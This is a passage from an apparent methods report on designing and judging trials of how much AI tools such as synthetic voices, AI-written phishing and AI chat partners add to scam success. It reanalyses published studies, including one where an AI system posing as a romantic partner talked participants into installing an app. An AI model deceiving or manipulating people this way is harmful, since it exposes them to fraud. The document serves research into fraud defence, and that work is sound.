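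*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims about AI, on the grounds that early results in a young field set precedents. With that threshold, 7.84 becomes about 13.3, and the two examples need roughly 1,160 and 6,500 people per group.

The same guidelines suggest that researchers with no better information should plan for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4, meaning a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. This is optimistic for a compliance rate, although the guidelines call it conservative. An effect of 0.3 would raise compliance from 10% to about 21%, and a trial planned to detect an increase of that size would recruit only about 170 people per group. If the tool raised compliance only to 15%, the trial would miss the effect about seven times in ten.

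Detecting an interaction takes even more people. In the invented trial of scripts and voices, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each of the four groups to detect the two-point interaction with 80% power.

### What "on par" rests on

In the 101-person email study, Heiding and colleagues concluded that fully automated AI emails performed on par with emails from human experts, because 54% of recipients clicked in both groups. But the AI group had only 26 people and the expert group 24, so the difference in click rates (AI minus expert) has a standard error of 14 percentage points and a 95% interval of about −28 to +27. The AI emails could therefore have been much worse or much better than the experts'. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 770 people per group.

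Heiding and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance. They assumed a large effect, a 5% significance level and 80% power, and arrived at 100 to 125 participants. Assuming a large effect suits a comparison between AI emails and crude spam, where the gap turned out to be 42 points, but not one between AI emails and those written by experts. With 25 people per group and an expert click rate of 54%, the study had 80% power to detect a difference only if the click rate for AI emails reached about 88%.

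The paper also describes the fully automated emails as slightly less accurate than those a human could edit, based on click rates of 53.8% and 56.0%. Those percentages imply that 14 people clicked in each group. The rates differ because the first group had 26 members and the second had 25.

Intervals for four of the comparisons described so far show how much the trials leave open:

| Comparison | People per group | U in points | 95% interval |
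|---|---|---|---|
| AI email against generic spam | 26 and 26 | +42 | +20 to +65 |
| AI email against experts' email | 26 and 24 | 0 | −28 to +27 |
| Recorded donation request, AI voice against human | about 110 each | about −8 | −20 to +3 |
| Live request, AI system against hired hacker | 20 and 20 | −10 | −41 to +21 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. The third comes from the 4,100-person survey by Heiding and colleagues, which had 37 conditions and therefore few people in each. Pooling the recordings of all five systems to calculate the AI rate in the donation scenario narrows the interval by about two points on each side, but it still includes zero.

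The survey's best-known figure is the 36% who would or might comply with a supposed sister in distress. The true rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 45%, which is precise enough to show that many people find the story persuasive. Researchers would need larger groups to compare two voices telling the same story. With 110 people in each group and a compliance rate of 24% for the human voice, they would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the rate for the AI voice were about 41% or higher.

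### Twenty-two people, two partners, one week

One experiment, a week of text chats in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, did find a large gap in favour of AI. The chats simulated the trust-building stage of a romance scam. The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 started the main study, but 10 withdrew, leaving 22 participants (14 women and 8 men) from 12 countries.

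The researchers told participants that they were studying how people form relationships online and that both of their partners would be people. One partner was an AI system that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a university employee with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their job. Participants spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each partner on WhatsApp. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%, which corresponds to 10 and 4 of the 22.

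Everyone received both requests, so people who installed both apps or neither don't show which partner was more persuasive. The exact McNemar test for paired data therefore uses only the people who complied with one partner and not the other. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have complied with the human as with the AI. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

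The paper calls the AI's compliance rate significantly higher but reports no test for it, and doesn't say how many people installed both apps. Five patterns fit the totals:

| Installed both apps | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The result is significant at the 5% level only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's. With any other pattern of installs, a gap this large could quite easily be due to chance. One more column in the published results would show which pattern occurred.

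The evidence on trust is stronger. Participants rated both partners on several scales, and the difference in the average across those scales had a p-value of 0.007. They also sent most of their messages to the AI. But the researchers wanted to know whether trust leads to compliance, and their only evidence on that was the 14 installations.

Another problem is that the human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may have had more use for a productivity app, and a larger sample wouldn't have fixed this. The researchers could have separated the effect of the partner from the effect of the app by randomly deciding which partner recommended which app to each participant.

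The withdrawals matter less than they might seem to. The paper attributes them to time commitment or interest, and a person who loses interest in a fraudster doesn't get defrauded. If none of the 10 people who left would have installed either app, the rates become 31% and 12.5%, and the gap shrinks from 27 percentage points to 19. The p-values stay the same because the test leaves out people who installed neither app.

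The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and mostly from a university. They argue that this makes the result conservative, since their participants were probably more digitally literate than the people criminal syndicates usually target. This is a reasonable argument that more of those people would comply, but a poor argument that the gap between the AI and human partners would be at least as large. Suppose that less experienced people would install the AI's app 60% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. Both rates would be higher than in the study, as the researchers expect, but the uplift would fall from 27 points to 10. Digital literacy also has no bearing on the different apps or the p-values.

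The paper also calls its results cautious because its human partners lacked the months of practice and the desperate motivation of workers in scam compounds, and so probably performed worse than real fraudsters would. But if they did, a real fraudster would have persuaded more than 18% of participants, and the AI's uplift over that person would be smaller than the study suggests.

### Lures and voices are samples too

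The AI partner in the romance study had two personas, one for each gender, and a single app to recommend. Even with 2,000 participants, the study would have measured very precisely how well those personas promoted that app, but it would have shown little about how AI partners compare with human ones in general. Likewise, a voice trial with one script shows little about synthetic voices in scam calls generally, however many people take part.

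Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment from Clark (1973), in which two experimenters want to know whether people score higher on a language task with nouns or with verbs. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and recruits participants. The first gets significantly higher scores for nouns, and the second for verbs. Each result is right for the words used, but both experimenters are wrong to assume that any other words would have given the same result. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

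In a fraud trial, the lures take the place of the words. A synthetic voice might help a caller who claims to be an automated bank service and hinder one who begs for a donation. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the standard deviation of the tool's effect across lures, and suppose that researchers pick k lures at random, deliver each one in both voices, and divide n people per voice evenly among them. The standard error of the average uplift is then approximately

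SE = √{τ²/k + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n}

More participants shrink only the second term. However many people take part, the standard error cannot fall below τ/√k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice model raises compliance by an average of five points, from 10% to 15%, and that τ, the standard deviation of the effect across lures, is eight points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the model would lower compliance for about a quarter of lures. A trial with four lures has a standard error of at least 8/√4 = 4 points, so its 95% interval extends about eight points either side of the estimate. But researchers would have to estimate τ from the same four lures, which widens the interval to about 13 points either side. Even with a million participants, they could still be unable to tell whether the model helps fraudsters on average.

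The table gives standard errors in points for other combinations, treating τ as known:

| Number of lures | 680 people per voice | 6,800 people per voice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Going from four lures to 20 improves precision far more than recruiting ten times as many people. For 80% power to detect a 5-point uplift, the standard error must be at most 5/2.8 ≈ 1.8 points, which is impossible with fewer than about 20 lures. With 40 lures, researchers would need about 1,370 people per voice, or 34 for each version of each lure. That is twice the 680 given by the simpler formula, but a well-funded survey could recruit that many.

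Nobody has measured τ for voice or video tools, and it could be much smaller than eight points. The published trials provide only weak evidence of its size. In the 4,100-person survey, the estimated uplift over a human voice differed by about nine points between two stories, but chance alone could explain that difference. A trial with many lures would also measure τ. If τ turned out to be two points, later trials could safely use fewer lures.

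A trial needs to sample voices for the same reason. If the effect also varies by eight points from one human speaker to another, a trial with 20 scripts and one speaker has a standard error of at least √(8²/20 + 8²/1) ≈ 8.2 points, the same as a trial with one script and 20 speakers. The two synthetic voices in the 2017 trial got different results with the same words, although that could be chance. A trial of voice cloning should clone many people's voices, since some may be easier to copy than others.

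Researchers commonly analyse such data with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the tool's average effect while allowing that effect to differ between lures. *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference?* (2020) explains that an effect generalises over people and test items only if the model lets it vary across both. Citing Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), it adds that power calculations have to include this variation. In a trial where each person receives one call, nobody hears both voices, so the model can estimate how the effect varies between lures and speakers, but not between people.

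Mixed effects models do not make up for having too few subjects or lures. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) describes simulations by Ryoo in which an analyst needed about 200 subjects to identify the right model. With only three or four lures, no model can estimate the variation between them well.

A single lure is sometimes enough. A bank that wants to know whether a cloned voice makes one well-known scam more effective can test only that scam. Quoting the bank's result as the uplift from voice cloning in general would be a mistake.

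### Many comparisons, few of them reported

At the 5% significance level, a comparison between two equally persuasive voices has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 37 conditions of the large voice survey allow 666 pairwise comparisons, of which about 33 would be significant by chance if every condition were the same. Readers therefore need to know how many of these comparisons the researchers tested.

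The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. The romance study reported five p-values for trust, so the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.01. The results for emotional trust (0.004) and overall trust (0.007) remain significant, but the result for feelings of connection (0.020) doesn't. The correction is somewhat too strict here because the overall score is an average of the others.

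Picking the best of several tools exaggerates its performance, even if no significance test is involved. If six voice systems all have a true compliance rate of 25% and each is tested on 110 people, the highest observed rate will average about 30%. A report that the best system outperformed a human at 25% would be true of the sample, even though the system's true rate is the same as the human's. Researchers can correct this by testing the best system again on new people.

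Selective reporting does similar damage across a whole field. Suppose many teams test a voice tool that raises compliance from 10% to 15%, with 100 people per group. About one team in five gets a significant result. An observed uplift has to exceed nine points to be significant, so all of these teams overestimate the true uplift of five points, reporting about 12 on average. If journals and news outlets ignore the other teams, readers will believe that the tool is more than twice as effective as it is. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* calls this an error of magnitude, and warns that small studies are also more likely to get the direction of an effect wrong.

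Commercial interests could push the other way. A company that sells fraud detection benefits when a trial finds a large uplift, while a company that sells voice models benefits from a small one and could publish only the trials that found no uplift. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers publicly register their protocol before collecting data, including a single main outcome and the analyses they plan to run. For a voice trial, the protocol should state whether "unsure" counts as compliance and whether people who never answered the phone stay in the total. Either decision can change the compliance rate by several percentage points, and a researcher who has already seen the data can guess in which direction.

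Readers should somewhat discount the effect found in a single trial, even a careful one. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

### How to show that a tool adds nothing

A non-significant difference doesn't support a developer's claim that its voice model gives fraudsters no uplift, because a small trial can miss a real effect. A trial of ten people, for example, would probably find no significant difference even if the model did help fraudsters.

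An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. Before the trial, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to treat as negligible. They conclude that two callers are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on both sides. They use 90% because it leaves a 5% chance of error at each end. For a claim of no uplift, only the upper end matters, because the concern is whether a model makes fraud more successful. Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.

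In the email study, the 90% interval for AI against experts extends up to +23 points, so the data support a claim of no uplift only if 23 extra clicks per 100 emails is negligible. Similarly, the voice survey found that some systems matched human ratings, but a reader needs an interval and a margin to know how close they were.

Ruling out a small uplift takes many people. If a synthetic and a human voice both have a true compliance rate of 10%, researchers need about 450 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of five points. They need about 2,800 per group to rule out two points and about 11,000 to rule out one. The number of lures also limits what a trial can rule out. With four lures and τ at eight points, the upper end of the interval would be at least 6.6 points above the estimate, so almost no result could rule out an uplift of five points.

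The choice of margin is a judgement about harm, and it must take into account how often the comparator succeeds. In the 2017 university trial, the human recording possibly tricked 2.0% of the people called and the male synthetic voice 0.7%, with the 90% interval for the difference reaching about +0.3 points at its upper end. With a margin of two points, the male synthetic voice would pass and the female one would fail, because its interval extends to +3.7 points. But since the human recording's success rate was only 2%, a large enough trial with that margin would also pass a voice that tricked nearly twice as many people as the recording did.

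## How much do the realism of the lure and the setting change the result?

A trial with enough people and lures can precisely measure compliance in a situation that hardly resembles fraud. Volunteers who listen to a clip at home, expect a trick and have no money at stake may comply more or less often than people who get a real scam call. This matters for an estimate of uplift if the artificial setting changes responses to one voice more than responses to the other.

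Suppose the invented rates from the voice-message trial hold in real life, with 20% of people complying with a synthetic voice and 15% with a human one. If an artificial setting adds ten points to both, the trial finds 30% and 25%. Both levels are badly wrong, but U is still five points. In general,

measured U = true U + (bias with the tool − bias with the comparator)

If an unrealistic setting shifts compliance by the same amount in both groups, the shift cancels out of U. The setting biases U when it affects compliance with the tool differently from compliance without it. For example, if participants listen for artificial voices because they expect them, compliance might fall to 12% with the synthetic voice and stay at 15% with the human one. The measured effect would then be −3 percentage points, although the tool adds five in real life.

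Some settings instead reduce both rates by the same proportion. If half the participants ignore the message regardless of the voice, the rates fall to 10% and 7.5%. U halves but the ratio is still 1.33, so in this case the ratio is the safer figure to apply to real life.

### Ten emails to the same staff

UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent its staff simulated phishing emails about once a month for eight months in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the clicks of 19,789 employees. About a fifth of them were a control group that saw only an error page if they clicked. The others saw one of four kinds of training. The table shows seven of the ten emails the centre used. The last column is the control group's click rate minus the average rate of the four trained groups.

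| Subject of the email | Share who clicked | Reduction from training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% | −0.3 |
| Login account | 1.9% | 2.3 |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% | 2.2 |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% | 3.0 |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% | 2.1 |
| Dress code | 27.7% | 2.9 |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% | 0.3 |

The most effective email drew 17 times as many clicks per recipient as the least effective. A researcher could not have predicted this from the themes alone, since the enrolment and vacation emails were both about staff benefits. A researcher who had sent only the password email would have concluded that the staff were nearly immune to phishing.

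The effect of training varied far less than the click rate. Across all ten emails, the standard deviation was about 10 points for the click rates and about 1.2 points for the reductions from training, part of which is chance. This is encouraging for uplift trials because it suggests that an unrepresentative lure can give a tolerable estimate of the difference between groups even if it gives a very poor estimate of how many people are fooled.

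This is only partly encouraging, because training lowered click rates by just 1.7 points on average, and a variation of 1.2 points is large by comparison. A trial that used only the vacation email would have found almost no benefit from training. The effect of a voice model could also depend more on the story used than the effect of training does, because a voice model changes the lure rather than the recipient.

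The number of attempts also changes the result. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues conclude that studies with only one or a few exposures very likely underestimate susceptibility. Repeated attempts can also change U. If people comply with 20% of synthetic calls and 15% of human ones, and each call is independent, then after eight calls 83% and 73% will have complied at least once, so the gap grows from five points to ten.

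### How trainers rate the difficulty of an email

Organisations that test their staff need to know whether a low click rate reflects careful employees or an obvious fake. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes a two-part method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed for this purpose.

First, the trainer counts the cues that could give the email away, because an email with fewer cues is harder to detect. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, links that hide their true address, missing logos and threatening language. Every instance counts, so five spelling mistakes are five cues. One to eight cues are "few", nine to 14 are "some" and 15 or more are "many".

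Second, the trainer judges premise alignment, which is how well the story fits the recipients' work. Five elements each get an even score from 0 to 8:

1. how closely the email mimics a workplace process
2. how relevant it is to the recipients' work
3. how well it fits current events, inside or outside the workplace
4. how much it makes people worry about not clicking
5. how far training or warnings have prepared people for it

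The last element helps people detect the email, so the trainer subtracts it:

premise alignment = (element 1 + element 2 + element 3 + element 4) − element 5

A total of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong. A grid then combines the two parts into a rating from "least difficult" to "very difficult".

An invented example is an email about new leave rules that contains seven cues, which counts as few. For hospital staff, its premise might score 6 + 8 + 4 + 4 − 2 = 20, which is strong, so the email would be rated very difficult to detect. For members of a seniors' club who no longer work, the premise might score 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, which is weak, and the rating would fall to moderately difficult. Because difficulty depends on the audience as well as the email, a trial that reports only the text of its lure doesn't give readers enough information to judge how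 difficult it was to detect.

The NIST Phish Scale rates how hard a phishing email is to spot, and no equivalent appears to exist for phone calls. Its measure of premise alignment, or how well the lure fits the target's circumstances, would transfer easily. Cues such as urgency or a claim of authority would too, but logos, links, attachments and page layout would not. Calls have other cues, such as accent, pace and delays before a reply, which change from one live conversation to the next. Nobody seems to have established how much each one matters. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) labels what a caller is trying to achieve at each point in a call, but not how hard the call is to resist.

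A scale for calls would have another problem in an uplift trial. If a synthetic voice removes a cue, such as a foreign accent, a rater who counts that cue will score the synthetic call as harder to detect. Researchers who then compared only calls with equal scores would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. They could avoid this by rating only the written script, which is the same for both voices.

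### What a recorded clip leaves out

*Vishing-Tactics-Bench* divides a fraudulent call into six tactics: making contact, building trust, applying psychological pressure, gathering information, directing the victim to move money, and isolating the victim from family, bank or police. The clips in *Can You Tell It's AI?* represented only the opening of a call, before the caller presses for information, so listeners never reached the point where a real victim loses anything.

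Longer recordings still leave out much of the experience of a real fraud attempt. The table lists six omissions and their likely consequences. Most of these consequences are inferred, because few trials have varied the omitted features.

| Missing from the clip | Effect of the omission on compliance | Could it change U? |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's own relative | Probably lowers it | Yes, in either direction: a familiar voice may move the listener, but the listener may also notice errors in a clone |
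| Caller identification | Lowers it if a faked number would have supported the story; raises it if an unknown number would have caused suspicion | Yes: without a trusted number, more depends on the voice, which can exaggerate what a clone adds |
| Dialogue | Either: the caller can't answer objections, and the listener can't ask a question that exposes the fraud | Yes: a recording hides an AI caller's delays and mistakes, but also any skill it has in replying |
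| Surprise | Probably lowers it | Yes, if listeners who are ready for the call pay more attention to the voice |
| Fear | Lowers it when the story depends on alarm | Yes, if frightened people notice fewer flaws in a synthetic voice |
| Time pressure | Probably lowers it | Yes, for the same reason as fear |

The evidence on time pressure comes from email. Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, deceived people during their ordinary work and then studied their responses. Insecure behaviour was associated with perceived time pressure and with requests that fitted what the person was expecting. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much compliance would fall without the pressure. Having other people around at work also helped with detection, so testing volunteers alone with headphones would raise compliance.

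Time pressure, fear and surprise may all change uplift by affecting how much attention people pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of relaxed listeners and 5% of frightened ones notice a faint flaw in a synthetic voice, and that everyone who notices it refuses. If 20% of each group would comply with a human voice or a flawless synthetic one, the flaw reduces compliance to 14% among relaxed listeners and 19% among frightened ones. U would then be −6 points in a calm trial but −1 in a frightening call, so the calm trial would understate how useful the tool is to fraudsters who frighten their targets.

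The effect of dialogue is harder to predict. A recording of ViKing's voice would have hidden the delays that most participants noticed, but a newer system that responds quickly and remembers every detail of its story might be more convincing in a conversation than in a recording. The survey of 4,100 people therefore can't replace a live trial, even if its voices are perfect, because how they reply is one of the main differences between an AI caller and a person.

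### When almost everyone refuses or complies

A lure can also hide a tool's effect by being too weak (a floor effect) or too strong (a ceiling effect). The table shows how a hypothetical tool that always multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.5 would perform with lures of different strengths. The last column gives the number of people needed to detect the effect with 80% power.

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | U in points | People per group |
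|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 | 910 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 380 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 1,260 |

The tool changes the odds by the same factor in every row, but a trial with 500 people per group would probably detect this effect only with the lure that half of people fall for. A small U from a lure that hardly anyone believes is therefore weak evidence that the tool would add little to a more convincing lure.

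Voice lures may often have success rates near zero. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, they succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 66.6% for phishing emails that appealed to greed and 50% for those that appealed to curiosity. A comparison between two voices in that setting would have had little chance of detecting one that did worse than the 6.6% baseline, and would have needed a very large sample to detect one that did slightly better.

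Researchers can avoid this by piloting several lures and choosing those with compliance rates between about 20% and 80%. This makes U easier to measure, but because the lures were chosen for their compliance rates, the rate in the trial does not describe ordinary fraud. Reporting it as the public's susceptibility would be misleading.

### Telling people that the study is about phishing

Participants in many trials know that some of what they see or hear is fake. Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013), in *Phishing for the Truth*, tested whether this matters. They asked 117 people to manage 50 emails in a role-play, and told only half that the study was about identifying phishing. The informed half managed the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

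The informed participants were better at telling phishing from genuine emails, rather than simply readier to call any email a fake. In signal detection theory, this is a rise in sensitivity rather than a shift in bias. *The design of phishing studies*, which appears to report the same experiment, warns that studies that ask people directly to identify phishing may not represent how people behave outside the study.

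By making people more sensitive to clues, priming can distort U as well as the level, and the direction depends on where the clues are. When researchers compare a clumsy human-written email with a polished AI-written one, a warning helps people catch the clumsy email but barely helps them catch the polished one, so the measured uplift rises. When they compare a natural human voice with a slightly robotic synthetic one, the warning mainly helps people catch the synthetic voice, so the measured uplift falls.

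The wording of the warning could matter as much as its presence. Telling people that "some voices may be artificial" directs their attention to the voice, which is the only difference between the human and artificial calls, whereas "some callers may be fraudsters" directs it to the story, which is the same in both. In the ViKing trial, disclosure fell steeply as the warnings grew stronger, but without human callers in each wave, we can't tell whether the warnings also changed U.

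Lab results can be consistent with field results even when the task puts participants somewhat on guard. In *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020) had 97 undergraduates each rate 160 emails on a scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". Some of the emails came from a set of 84 that the researchers had already used in a field trial. In that trial, 158 people who did not know the study was about phishing received one email a day for 21 days, and a browser plug-in recorded their clicks. The students tended to rate emails that had drawn more clicks in the field as less suspicious.

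This is the best evidence here that an artificial setting can preserve comparisons between lures even when it distorts how often people fall for them. But the ranking of emails carried over only in part, and the click rates for individual emails were imprecise because about 40 people received each one in the field. The lab and field groups were also different people, so the result can't show whether those who do badly in the lab are the ones who would click at home. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for voices. Researchers could use calls already made in a field trial to check whether a cheap survey ranks voices correctly.

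Online surveys often screen out people who answer carelessly, which also affects how attentive the sample is. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) points out that this may remove people a phishing study needs, since attention is thought to influence the results. In a voice trial, the people who fail an attention check might be those least likely to notice a synthetic voice, so dropping them could make the tool seem less effective.

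### When attacks are rare

In a typical recognition survey, about half the clips are fake, but most calls outside the laboratory are genuine, and people tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. Sawyer and Hancock tested this with phishing in 2018 by giving people 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest.

If the same happens with phone calls, trials with many fakes overstate how well people detect fraud and so understate compliance. But the evidence is weak because, as the security company Kaspersky notes, Sawyer and Hancock's experiment had only 33 participants, all students. If the groups were equal in size, the 1% group had 11 students who received three attacks each, or 33 attacks in all.

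Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the finding with real emails and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails each participant saw, and neither the miss rate nor the sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. This master's thesis is a reason not to correct a trial's results for rarity by any particular amount, though it doesn't show that rarity has no effect.

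How often people hear artificial voices could bias U in the same way as a warning. Survey participants who hear one in every second clip learn what to listen for. Someone who hears one a month has no reason to listen for it, so a flaw that gives the voice away in the survey may go unnoticed on the phone.

### Three thousand calls that nobody expected

The university trial in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* avoided most of these problems because Tu, Doupé and colleagues phoned staff and faculty at work without warning. People who pressed 1 to continue heard a second message asking for the last four digits of their Social Security number. Anyone who then pressed a digit heard a debriefing and could answer a short survey.

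Even with realistic calls, the success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Of the 3,000 people, 256 (8.5%) pressed 1, 148 (4.9%) entered digits, 111 (3.7%) were possibly tricked, and 35 (1.2%) said the call had convinced them. Of those who pressed 1, 58% went on to enter digits.

The comparison between voices also depends on which action counts as falling for the scam. When a male American voice delivered the tax threat, 12 people pressed 1 after hearing the synthetic version and nine after the human one. At a later step, six people entered digits after the synthetic version and eight after the human one, though either difference could be due to chance.

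The trial varied seven features of the call: area code, displayed name, type of voice, gender, accent, the organisation the caller claimed to represent, and the story. Testing every combination would have required 384 groups, so the researchers chose a standard call (a tax threat from a Washington number in a male synthetic voice) and mostly changed one feature at a time.

The organisation the caller claimed to represent and the story the caller told had the clearest effect. Calls claiming to come from the tax authority may have tricked 3 of 600 people, compared with 39 of 600 for calls about pay or a bonus from a supposed university office. The two sets of calls also showed different area codes, but the gap is still large among calls that shared a local code.

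The paper's abstract attributes the effect to faked caller ID instead, which somewhat overstates the results. The gain from displaying a department's name was not significant. The effect of the area code was significant after correction for multiple tests. A toll-free number possibly tricked 12 people, and the Washington number two. An American accent possibly tricked six people and an Indian accent three, a difference well within chance.

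The standard call, which had two victims, was also the control for the tests of voice type and gender, so a chance result in that one small group could skew all of these comparisons. If two was unusually low and a typical result would have been six, the human voice's advantage disappears and the toll-free number's shrinks from ten people to six.

Tu and colleagues also compared the voices using a standard call, about tax, that fooled very few people, so any effect of the voice would have been hard to detect. In the survey, most people who explained why the tax call had not convinced them said that the tax authority would never ring like that, or that they already knew about such scams. The voice could hardly matter to someone who had rejected the story. The payroll message possibly tricked 7% with a synthetic voice, which left more room for a human voice to do better or worse, but Tu and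 colleagues did not record a human version. One person who heard the payroll message gave the synthetic voice as a reason for not believing it.

Several events disrupted the trial during the week. The journalism school emailed its staff a warning within hours, the telephone office blocked some calls, and complaints led to a pause of about 12 hours. These events probably lowered the overall success rate a little but are unlikely to have biased the comparisons, because the researchers assigned people at random and ran all ten groups at the same time, so each group faced the same interruptions.

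The calls were realistic for office phones in 2017, but most Americans' phones are mobile, and a person at home may respond differently from an employee at a desk. Asking for only four digits may also have made people more willing to comply, although two listeners found the request suspicious because a real payroll office would have asked for the full number.

### A government impostor and older adults

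University employees are a poor guide to retired people, whom many fraudsters prefer to target. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, tested 644 older adults with an experiment that mimicked a real impostor scam. Of these, 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of that group, about 12% of all participants, gave personal information that could have compromised them.

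The 12% is several times the rate in the university trial, but the two can't be compared directly because the trials used different stories, requests and ways of counting, and their targets differed in age. The 16.4% is almost identical to the 16.5% from the survey of 4,100 people, but it doesn't confirm that figure. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the two studies measured different outcomes and the survey relied on what people said they would do.

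Yu and colleagues did not compare voices, so their result bears only on the level, but it helps show who is missing from other trials. Vulnerability was associated with cognition, financial literacy and awareness of scams. People who join online studies of synthetic voices may well score higher on all three than the people fraudsters reach most easily, which would make the trials' compliance rates too low. If these easily reached people also find synthetic voices harder to notice, U would be inaccurate too.

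### Which kinds of unrealism bias uplift

When an unrealistic feature of a trial affects both voices alike, it mainly changes the overall compliance rate. Play money, a university's reputation, a news story about scams in the week of the trial, or many unanswered calls will make people more or less compliant whichever voice they hear. The comparison between the voices can still hold, at least as a ratio, as long as compliance isn't close to 0% or 100%.

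The measured uplift may be wrong if the setting changes how much the voice affects the listener's decision. Asking participants about AI makes the voice matter more than it would in ordinary life. So does leaving out caller ID, because the listener then has only the voice to identify the caller by. A story that nobody believes makes the voice matter less. If a stranger's voice stands in for the listener's sister, the trial leaves out the familiar voice that a clone is supposed to supply.

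These biases shift the result in different directions. When participants are listening for artificial speech, a synthetic voice looks less effective than it is. Leaving out caller ID can make a clone look more effective than it is, and leaving out dialogue could bias the result either way. The existing surveys combine several of these biases, so their near-zero estimates of U could be too high or too low, and adding participants would not show which.

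Researchers can test whether an unrealistic feature biases the result by randomising that feature. In an invented trial, researchers warn half of the people in each voice group beforehand that some voices may be artificial. Without the warning, compliance is 20% with the synthetic voice and 15% with the human one. With it, the rates are 10% and 12%. The warning lowers both rates and also moves U, the synthetic rate minus the human rate, from +5 to −2 points, so results from warned participants would be a poor guide to calls that come without warning. If U had stayed near five points in both halves, researchers could use warned volunteers for later comparisons despite their lower compliance. The test needs a large sample, but researchers could run it once with a cheap survey and apply the result to many later trials of similar voices.

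## Do trial results predict losses to real fraud?

If susceptibility trials predict how people respond to real fraud, those who do badly in a trial should also run into more trouble on their own devices. Researchers have tested this for email, but nobody appears to have tested it for voice or video.

### Do people with low scores come to more harm?

Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, tested members of the Security Behavior Observatory, a long-running study that records activity on volunteers' home computers. The 98 participants, mostly students and retired people, played an office worker and judged 38 emails, half of them phishing. Their ability to tell phishing from genuine emails was unrelated to the presence of malicious software, files or web addresses on their computers, but it correlated with their own answers to a questionnaire about security habits.

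In *Better Beware*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019) examined the same participants' confidence. On average, participants were 85% confident and 67% correct. Those whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have a malicious file. The correlation was −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation.

This link is weak evidence. Of the 93 people in the comparison, 84 had a malicious file, so the result depends on the nine who did not. The analysis also tested 12 correlations, covering two measures of confidence, three sets of emails and two outcomes (files and web addresses). Correcting for them would lower the significance threshold to about 0.004, below the p-value of 0.009. The amount of software on a computer predicted malicious files more consistently than anything the owner did with the emails.

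The outcome is also a poor measure of harm from phishing. A malicious file can arrive with a free game, and someone who types a bank password into a fake website may never download one. So researchers can't tell from the logs whether low scorers lose more money.

A trial can estimate uplift without identifying who is vulnerable. If everyone had the same 15% chance of complying with any scam call, one person's response today would not help predict their response tomorrow, but the group's compliance rate would be about 15% on both days. A trial's failure to predict individual behaviour is therefore a good reason not to use its scores to pick staff for extra training, but a much weaker reason to doubt its comparison between two voices.

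### From compliance to losses

Even a perfect estimate of the compliance rate covers only one step of a fraud. The total loss depends on a chain:

losses = attempts × share reached × share engaging × share complying × average loss − money that banks stop

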